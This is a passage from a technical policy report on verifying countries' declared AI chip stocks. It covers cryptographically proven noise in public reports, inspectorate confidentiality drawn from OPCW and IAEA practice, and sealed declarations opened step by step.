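Country A cannot control the noise because it has to seal its bits before it sees the public coins. If it sealed 10,000 zeros in the hope of a low total, the public coins would turn about half of them into ones. The inspectorate cannot control the noise either, since fair secret bits stay fair whichever ones the public coins flip. The inspectorate also never learns the noise, because it knows which bits were flipped but not what they were. Country A inevitably learns the noise, because it knows both its true total and the published one. Country A also has its own reason to choose its bits at random, because a rival that correctly guessed they were all zeros could calculate the noise from the public coins.

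The order of these steps also matters in surveys where each respondent adds noise to their own answer. In *Robust, Lightweight Locally Differentially Private Histogram Estimation* (2026), the server sends its share of the randomness only after the respondent proves that they know what is in their seal.

Biswas and Cormode also prove that no protocol of this kind can be secure against both the declarer and the checker if both have unlimited computing power. No seal can perfectly hide a number and also perfectly prevent the declarer from changing it. If only one number fits a seal, a powerful enough checker can try every possibility until it finds that number. If every number fits equally well, the checker learns nothing, but a powerful enough declarer can find a key that opens the seal to a different number.

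The seals described above are of the second type. A large quantum computer could forge them by solving the mathematical problem that protects them, but it could not read the numbers in old ones. This seems the better choice for compute reports, because a forger needs such a computer by the time it publishes, whereas an intelligence agency could store seals that hide their numbers less perfectly and open them decades later.

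### Refusing and retrying

Country A learns the noise just before it publishes, so it could pretend that its computer had failed whenever it disliked the result. With an excess of 100,000 and noise of 50,000, an honest report would set off the alarm in 64 per cent of quarters, and Country A would have a reason to pretend in each of them.

No protocol can force Country A to publish. Bell and colleagues therefore set a standard that a single data holder can be held to. If it distorts the distribution of the results, the chance of a visible failure must be at least as large as the distortion. They argue that Biswas and Cormode's definition is impossible to meet in this case, because it treats a random result as if it had one correct answer. An agreement would have to treat a missing report as seriously as an alarm, or a state would stop reporting in the quarters when it was over its ceiling.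 Bell and colleagues recommend allowing a small rate of genuine computer errors and penalising a data holder that exceeds it.

The public coins also have to come from a source outside the prover's control. Cryptographers often remove the back-and-forth from a proof by having the prover calculate the checker's random questions from its own earlier messages, using a function with unpredictable output. Bell and colleagues show that this is insecure for noise, because the prover can rerun the procedure in private until it gets noise it likes. With ten tries, Country A could reduce its chance of an alarm from 64 per cent to about 1 per cent, and its published proof would still pass every check.

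Bell and colleagues suggest that a public registrar could handle the interactive steps once on everyone's behalf, without learning the data. The registrar could take its coins from NIST's randomness beacon, which publishes timestamped random numbers. Any government, including one that took no part in the exchange, could then check that the coins appeared after Country A had sealed its bits. Rivals of the United States might not trust an American beacon, but they could ask for several governments to generate the coins jointly, which would keep the coins fair as long as at least one of those governments was honest.

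### Running times and other kinds of noise

Biswas and Cormode timed their protocol on a count of a million yes-or-no answers with 262,144 coins. The calculations took about 19 seconds on an ordinary Apple computer, excluding the time to send messages. Making and checking the proofs that each seal contained a 0 or a 1 took about 13 seconds, and the joint coin tosses took five.

At that speed, the steps for Country A's 10,000 coins would take less than a second. If Country A counted in single H100-equivalents instead of thousands, the steps would take about eight days, because the number of coins grows with the square of the noise and would reach 10 billion.

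Bell and colleagues' version is faster. For a similar count, the data holder took 4 seconds to generate the sealed noise, compared with an estimated 53 for the earlier protocol, and the checker took 5 seconds instead of 45. Most of the improvement seems to come from a tighter formula for the number of coins, which gives about 21,000, compared with 263,000 from Biswas and Cormode's formula.

Biswas and Cormode left Laplace and Gaussian noise as an open problem. Sun and He (2025), in *VDDP*, solved it for a whole-number version of Laplace noise. They generate two random numbers that are usually small and subtract one from the other. An independent flip of a weighted coin sets each binary digit of the two numbers. If Country A counted in single H100-equivalents, Laplace noise with a scale of 50,000 would take 20 digits per number, or 40 coin flips in all. The chance that either number would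 need more digits is about two in a billion.

Sun and He report that their method generated the proof between 50 and about 4,000,000 times faster than the coin-counting method, with the largest gain when privacy was strongest. With an ε of 0.001, the coin-counting method took more than half an hour. They also split the random seed, the starting number from which a computer generates the noise, between the declarer and the checker. The declarer seals its part first and the checker then announces the other, so the two sides no longer have to toss a separate public coin for every bit.

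Meisingseth, Rechberger and Schmid (2025), in *Random Variable Commitments for Any Sampleable Distribution, and a Certified Laplace Mechanism*, proved that sealed random draws are possible for any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. Pang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Noisette*, also covered continuous noise and accounted for the privacy lost when computers round off decimals, a problem that earlier work on verifiable Gaussian noise had left unsolved. Their protocols ran orders of magnitude faster than earlier ones. Country A could therefore prove that it drew either Laplace or Gaussian noise honestly, so it can choose between them on other grounds.

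The seals would also work with the square-root method, in which each report reuses part of the noise from earlier quarters. The inspectorate can multiply a sealed number by a public weight without opening it. Country A would seal one new draw each quarter. The inspectorate would then scale the fractional weights up to whole numbers and use them to combine the new seal with the old ones.

### Cheaper arrangements

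The inspectorate could draw the noise itself, which needs no new cryptography. It would have to know Country A's exact total and keep the noise secret from rival governments, even though some of its staff may be their citizens. Country A would see every draw, so it could check for bias by testing whether the average is close enough to zero. For twenty honest draws, the average should be within about 22,000 of zero 95 per cent of the time. But Country A could not prove a bias to anyone else without revealing its total, and rivals could not check the draws at all. This option makes most sense if the inspectorate already has exact counts and all parties trust it.

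Country A and a rival could instead each supply half of the random seed, but if the rival learned the whole seed, it could calculate the noise and subtract it. Secure two-party computation avoids this by letting both sides enter secret numbers into a joint calculation that reveals only the noisy total. Bell and colleagues decided against it because it is more cumbersome and convinces only the rival that takes part. Every other government would have to run its own calculation with fresh noise, and if ten of them pooled their results, the noise in the average would fall from 50,000 to about 16,000.

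A third option is to seal the noise and open it years later. Country A would seal its half of the seed, the inspectorate would announce the other half, and Country A would calculate the noise from both. Once Country A opened the seal, anyone could repeat the calculation. This needs no zero-knowledge proofs, and Bell and colleagues note that some older coin-tossing protocols also let one side learn the result late. The inspectorate's half is essential. If Country A had just sealed a noise value of −100,000, opening it would show that Country A had used that value, but not that it had drawn it at random.

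Opening the draws late reveals the exact total in the old report, because anyone can then subtract the noise. Rivals also learn Country A's current total if its stock has not changed since then, and if it has grown, only the later changes remain hidden. Under the square-root method, old draws also make up part of the noise in newer reports. Opening the first ten quarters' draws would reduce the noise in the twentieth report from 101,000 to about 95,000, which is a small loss compared with revealing the exact stock in the tenth quarter.

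It also means that inspectors discover cheating late. A state that exceeded its ceiling in the first year might have finished using the extra chips, or left the agreement, by the time the seals were due to be opened. The parties could open a few reports early, chosen at random. If Country A had cheated in ten of its twenty reports, opening two would expose the cheating 76 per cent of the time. But when a country's stock changes slowly, two exact totals reveal nearly as much as twenty.

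Late opening therefore suits a state whose figures stop being sensitive within a few years. A state that wants to keep its total secret indefinitely needs the zero-knowledge proof, and computing time is no longer a good reason to avoid it.

### What the proof leaves unproved

These methods show that Country A added honestly drawn noise to the number it sealed, but not that this number matches the chips in its buildings. If Country A had 2,100,000 H100-equivalents, it could seal site figures that add up to 2,000,000, follow every step and pass every check. Its reports would have the same distribution as those of the careful cheat who subtracts 100,000 before adding genuine noise.

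Biswas and Cormode count changing the inputs as cheating. In their main setting, many people seal their own answers and publish the seals, so the organiser cannot change an answer unnoticed. A state that reports its own chips, however, chooses the inputs itself. Bell and colleagues assume in their main analysis that the data holder seals its data honestly. Their extension for dishonest holders requires the holder to prove that it knows what is in the seals and that the records have the right form, but false records in the right form would also pass.

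Country A's ten operators could publish seals on their own site figures, so that the government could not alter a figure without the operator's help. This would be useful if the operators were independent companies, but a government can pressure companies, and it runs its military sites itself. The seals also would not cover a secret eleventh site.

Proving that the noise was drawn honestly achieves very little if nobody ever checks the sealed figures, because a state willing to lie can falsify them before adding noise. The proof becomes valuable when inspectors can compare those figures with physical counts and outside evidence. It would then prevent Country A from blaming an unlucky draw for a gap between the physical count and its published total, leaving only a counting mistake or a false declaration as explanations.

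## Giving inspectors exact figures and others protected ones

Inspectors need exact figures and most other readers do not, so the main way to reconcile noise with detection is to give each audience its own version of the report.

### A version for each reader

For Country A, the arrangement could work like this:

1. Each quarter, Country A gives the inspectorate the exact count and the location of all ten sites.
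2. Other states and the public get a band that ends at the ceiling or, if they insist on a number, a noisy national total.
3. The inspectorate compares the exact total with the ceiling and checks some of the sites in person.
4. On a fixed date, it publishes one of three agreed phrases about every state: within the ceiling, above the ceiling, or not yet confirmed.

This arrangement deals with false alarms, because the inspectorate can confirm that Country A complies even when noise pushes its published total to 2,060,000. In the earlier example with noise of 224,000, it also raises the chance of catching a hidden stock of 150,000 from 16 to 80 per cent. Since nobody has to use the public figure to find violations, it can be as vague as other states will accept.

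If the inspectorate finds 2,100,000 H100-equivalents, it should first ask for a confidential recount in case of a clerical error. If the excess is real, it can give the details to the agreement's governing body, but its public statement should say only that Country A is above the ceiling, because announcing an excess of 100,000 would reveal the exact total. The fixed date also matters because, if the inspectorate usually announced compliance as soon as it had confirmed it, any delay would suggest a violation.

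### What a finding gives away

Even a finding of compliance reveals information about the true total. Suppose Country A publishes a total of 2,060,000 with noise of 50,000. A rival with no other information would put the true total at about 2,060,000, give or take 50,000. Once the inspectorate confirms that the true total is no more than 2,000,000, the rival's estimate falls to about 1,976,000, give or take 21,000.

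An exact finding, like a band, has no finite ε, but it reveals only which side of the ceiling Country A is on, which the parties signed the agreement to learn. It does not help anyone tell apart two compliant totals, such as 1,900,000 and 1,950,000.

More information leaks if the inspectorate answers other questions. If a rival could ask whether Country A's total was above any number it chose, five answers would narrow a range of 0 to 2,000,000 down to 62,500. Similarly, if the ceiling drops by 100,000 and a state with a constant stock exceeds it for the first time, everyone learns that state's total to within 100,000. Negotiators should therefore list the permitted findings in advance and count the information they reveal along with what the noisy totals reveal.

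### How existing inspectorates handle secrets

The chemical weapons inspectorate, OPCW, already lets some of its staff see more detail than other states can. The treaty's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* requires it to request as little information as it needs and to share that information only with staff who need it. It may publish general information about how the treaty is working, but needs a state's consent to release anything else about that state. Inspection reports contain only facts relevant to compliance, and staff make them less sensitive where necessary before other states see them. A state gets at least 30 days' notice before an employee is cleared to see its confidential data.

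Unlike in the plan for Country A, member states routinely receive each other's declarations. The confidentiality rules therefore protect chemical companies from the public and competitors more than they protect governments from rivals. According to OPCW's *Update on the Secure Information Exchange System* (2026), the organisation sent redacted declarations to 35 states in 2025 through an electronic system that replaces the diplomatic pouch. By April 2026, 69 states had registered for the system, and 42 of the 72 annual declarations received that year had come through it.

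The public sees much less. OPCW's *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025) lists which states filed, in which categories and on what dates, but gives no quantities. Even a filing date can reveal that a state has something to declare in a category, just as a "C" for "confidential" does in a climate table.

Under the annex, staff should also store data, as far as possible, in a form that does not identify the facility. This would do little to protect Country A, because anyone who knew its data centres would recognise an anonymous entry of 600,000.

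Nuclear inspectors work under similar restrictions. The IAEA's safeguards rules, as reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), forbid staff to disclose commercial or industrial secrets except to the Director General and authorised colleagues. The agency's findings are also sensitive. In the summary of *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020), the IAEA reports that it could no longer conclude that all nuclear material in one state was in peaceful use. The summary does not name the state, but if the agency listed the states that received this conclusion each year, anyone could identify it by comparing two lists. The report is marked for restricted distribution, but a public blog hosts a copy.

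In climate reporting, a review can reveal information about confidential figures. If expert reviewers persuade a country to correct one and nothing else changes, the difference between the original and revised national totals is the size of the correction.

### Leaks and accusations

The OPCW's rules did not prevent a serious leak. In May 2019 a website published an inspector's unauthorised assessment of a suspected chemical attack in Douma, Syria. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) says the inspector had given university professors a USB drive containing files in the organisation's most secret category, after misleading them into thinking the OPCW had officially engaged them. A second inspector kept discussing secret information with staff after he left. Both had signed secrecy agreements, and neither cooperated with the inquiry. The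 investigators interviewed 29 people but could not establish who had given the document to the website. They came from outside the OPCW, but the OPCW was still investigating its own critics.

By this account, neither man was working for a foreign government. The second had written to the OPCW's head to challenge the final report on Douma. A compute inspector who believed that Country A was cheating and the inspectorate was covering it up might feel justified in publishing the exact figures. Strict limits on what an inspectorate may say can therefore give staff a motive to leak, so they need a confidential way to dispute a finding.

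The IAEA faces complaints about leaks. Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) shows that the Associated Press described a confidential report on Iran on 13 November 2026, the day the agency sent it to member states. A week earlier, Iran's nuclear chief had accused the agency's director of passing information to Iran's enemies, according to Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026). In Sputnik's *US & European Influence Destroys IAEA's Credibility* (2026), an Iranian spokesman blames Western pressure for repeated early leaks to the media. The Associated Press story supports the complaint about early leaks but not the accusation against the director, because any member state could have passed the report on. Still, a state that suspects its inspectors has a reason, or at least an excuse, to stop cooperating.

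The risk of a leak grows with the number of people who have access. Suppose forty people can see Country A's exact figures, and each has a one in a thousand chance of leaking them in any year. The chance of at least one leak in five years is 18 per cent. Halving the number of people would reduce it to just under 10 per cent. One leak could undo most of the protection that noise gave the public reports, because chip stocks usually change slowly.

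Baker and colleagues warn that verification without enough restraint could compromise sensitive information and concentrate power. One of their safeguards is to require several parties to approve any enforcement action. An inspectorate could likewise require officials from several countries to approve any request to open Country A's figures.

### When the inspector is the rival

An agreement between two countries may have no neutral inspectorate. Each side then inspects the other, so any exact figures given to inspectors go to the rival. A state can get round this with a sealed declaration, committing to the whole declaration at the start but opening it one piece at a time as inspections proceed.

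Glaser and Philippe (2017) explored the idea for nuclear warheads in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification*. Philippe, Glaser and Felten then applied it to North Korea in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*. The United States wanted a complete list of North Korea's nuclear and missile sites, which North Korea did not want to hand over because it could serve as a list of targets.

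Their design relies on a hash function, which turns any data into a short string. Nobody can feasibly find two sets of data that give the same string, or work backwards from the string if the data include a long random number. The declaration works as follows:

1. Lay a grid over the map. North Korea needs 151,200 points, each about a mile from the next.
2. Seal an entry for every point, either describing a site or stating that there is none. North Korea probably has 100 to 200 sites to declare.
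3. Hash the sealed entries in pairs, then hash the results in pairs, and continue until one string is left. Give that string to the other side.
4. Before an inspection, open one entry and supply the 18 neighbouring hashes that the other side needs to recalculate the final string.

If the state had changed the entry, the recalculated string would not match. The other entries stay hidden. An entry can also have layers, so that a state first reveals the type of site and later, just before inspectors arrive, its contents.

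A rival that suspects a hidden site can give its coordinates. The state must then prove whether it declared that site. Inspectors can check a declared site later, but they make a special visit to an undeclared one. Philippe and colleagues argue that this risk of exposure gives the state a reason to declare everything. However, each answer confirms or corrects the rival's intelligence, so an agreement would have to limit the number of challenges.

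Dividing a declaration into smaller entries can also help inspectors find false ones while seeing less of a state's stock. If one of Country A's ten site entries were false, inspectors who opened three at random would have a 30 per cent chance of finding it, and would see the figures for three whole sites. If Country A instead sealed its stock as 2,000 blocks of 1,000 H100-equivalents and 100 entries were false, inspectors who opened 60 at random, or 3 per cent of the stock, would have about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false entry. Neither method would find a site that Country A had left out of its declaration.

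Patton and Podvig (2025), in *Verification Without a Treaty*, suggest a version that needs no partner. A state that has promised to limit its missiles would seal a declaration, use a public random number to choose a silo, and let others confirm by satellite that it was empty. Satellites cannot count chips inside a building, so a compute version would still need people or trusted devices there.

### What has been built and tested

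Philippe and colleagues offered a design with worked examples, while *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) describes a working prototype. Each warhead has a "passport", a chain of sealed records. Whenever someone moves, repairs or dismantles the warhead, its owner seals a new record with fields such as the time, location and type of work. The owner also sends a zero-knowledge proof that the change follows the treaty's rules, for example that a journey took a plausible time. At agreed intervals, the other side can choose records and ask to see particular fields.

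Since Russia and the United States distrust each other's cryptography, the prototype hashes everything with both an American and a Russian function, so a forger would have to defeat both. The tests covered 151 cases based on invented records and rules. Preparing a proof took about 37 minutes on a server with 64 gigabytes of memory, and checking it took about 23 milliseconds. For a treaty with 10,000 updates a day, Perry estimates that 30 years of records would fill about 22 gigabytes. Preparing that many proofs would take about 260 such servers running continuously. A hash function designed for zero-knowledge proofs would be much faster, but to use one, each government would have to give up the standard it trusts.

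Perry's team showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023. A demonstration to one government does not show that two rivals would accept the system, but the system should be fast enough for a compute report. If Country A's proofs took as long as the prototype's, ten site records a quarter would need about six hours on one server.

Opening a field can reveal more than its contents. In one of Perry's examples, a record shows that someone removed a component without moving the warhead. The other side can infer the warhead's previous location and that the component used to be there. If Country A opened a record showing 110,000 H100-equivalents after a delivery of 10,000, a rival could infer that the previous total was 100,000. The timing of a new seal can also reveal a delivery, because a rival could match the seal with lorries in a satellite image. Sealing one record per site each quarter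 would hide the dates of deliveries.

The cryptography also cannot ensure that the original records are true. Perry argues that governments keep accurate warhead databases because losing track of a weapon is dangerous, and because foreign intelligence could expose false records. The first reason is weaker for chips, because a government that left 10,000 chips out of its records would run much less risk than one that left out warheads.

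Zero-knowledge proofs could also let a rival check whether a country's declared compute is within the agreed ceiling, which is the main question in a compute agreement. In principle, Country A could prove that its sealed site figures add up to no more than 2,000,000 without revealing the total. The check would be exact, and inspectors would open only a sample of the figures to check that they were true.

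### Measuring what an inspector learns

Designers need a common scale to compare these options. Macdonald and Kemp (2018), in *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols*, propose measuring how much closer an inspector's beliefs move to the truth. For a single fixed secret, an inspector who comes to think the true value twice as likely as before has learned one bit, and one who comes to think it four times as likely has learned two.

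An inspector's average learning has two parts. Natural learning is what an inspector with accurate expectations about a type of warhead would still learn by measuring one example. Corrective learning is the additional learning from correcting false expectations. A warhead's owner can calculate natural learning without knowing what the inspector believes, so it sets a minimum for the average learning.

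In a simulation of 10,000 warheads, Macdonald and Kemp's measure tracked the error in the inspector's estimate much better (correlation 0.88) than the usual measure (0.45), which counts any fall in uncertainty as learning. When the owner added a secret random amount to the data, the inspector became more confident in wrong answers. The usual measure counted this as learning, while Macdonald and Kemp's fell in almost every case.

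For Country A's total, the natural part is zero, because there is only one true total and no class of similar ones. The result therefore depends entirely on a guess about what the rival believes. The table assumes that the true total is 2,000,000 and that the rival's estimate has a standard deviation of 200,000. Each entry is the average number of bits the rival learns.

| What the rival receives | Rival's estimate is 2,000,000 | Rival's estimate is 2,400,000 |
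|---|---|---|
| Exact total, to the nearest thousand | 9.0 | 11.9 |
| Total with noise of 50,000 | 1.4 | 4.1 |
| Total with noise of 224,000 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| Finding that the total is within the ceiling | 1.0 | 5.5 |

A rival that had overestimated Country A's stock would learn more from the finding of compliance than from either noisy total, so adding more noise could not preserve a bluff about holding 2,400,000. A rival that had guessed 1,600,000 would learn almost nothing from the finding, because it already expected Country A to comply.

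Unlike ε, this measure sets no limit that holds for every rival, and it covers only privacy. Macdonald and Kemp were still working on a matching measure of how well a design exposes fakes, so a negotiator would need to consider the detection probability alongside the number of bits.

### Where noise still has a job

When many states share an inspectorate they trust, adding noise to the figures given to others is useful if other members or the public want to follow the approximate size of Country A's stock. The noise does not help a violator because the inspectorate uses the exact figures. If other readers only need to know whether Country A complies, the inspectorate's finding or a band is enough.

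In a two-country agreement, adding noise to the figures that the rival checks weakens the inspection. Sealed entries and a proof that they respect the ceiling serve both sides better. Noise in a public version can still hide the exact figures from third countries and competing companies, as long as both governments keep what they learn to themselves. Country A could calculate the public version from the same sealed figures and prove that it drew the noise honestly.

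Noise may be most useful before states agree to any ceiling. States that want to build confidence could voluntarily exchange approximate totals without admitting inspectors or accusing each other of violations. An error of 100,000 would matter much less, because nobody would use the figure to decide whether a state had broken a promise.
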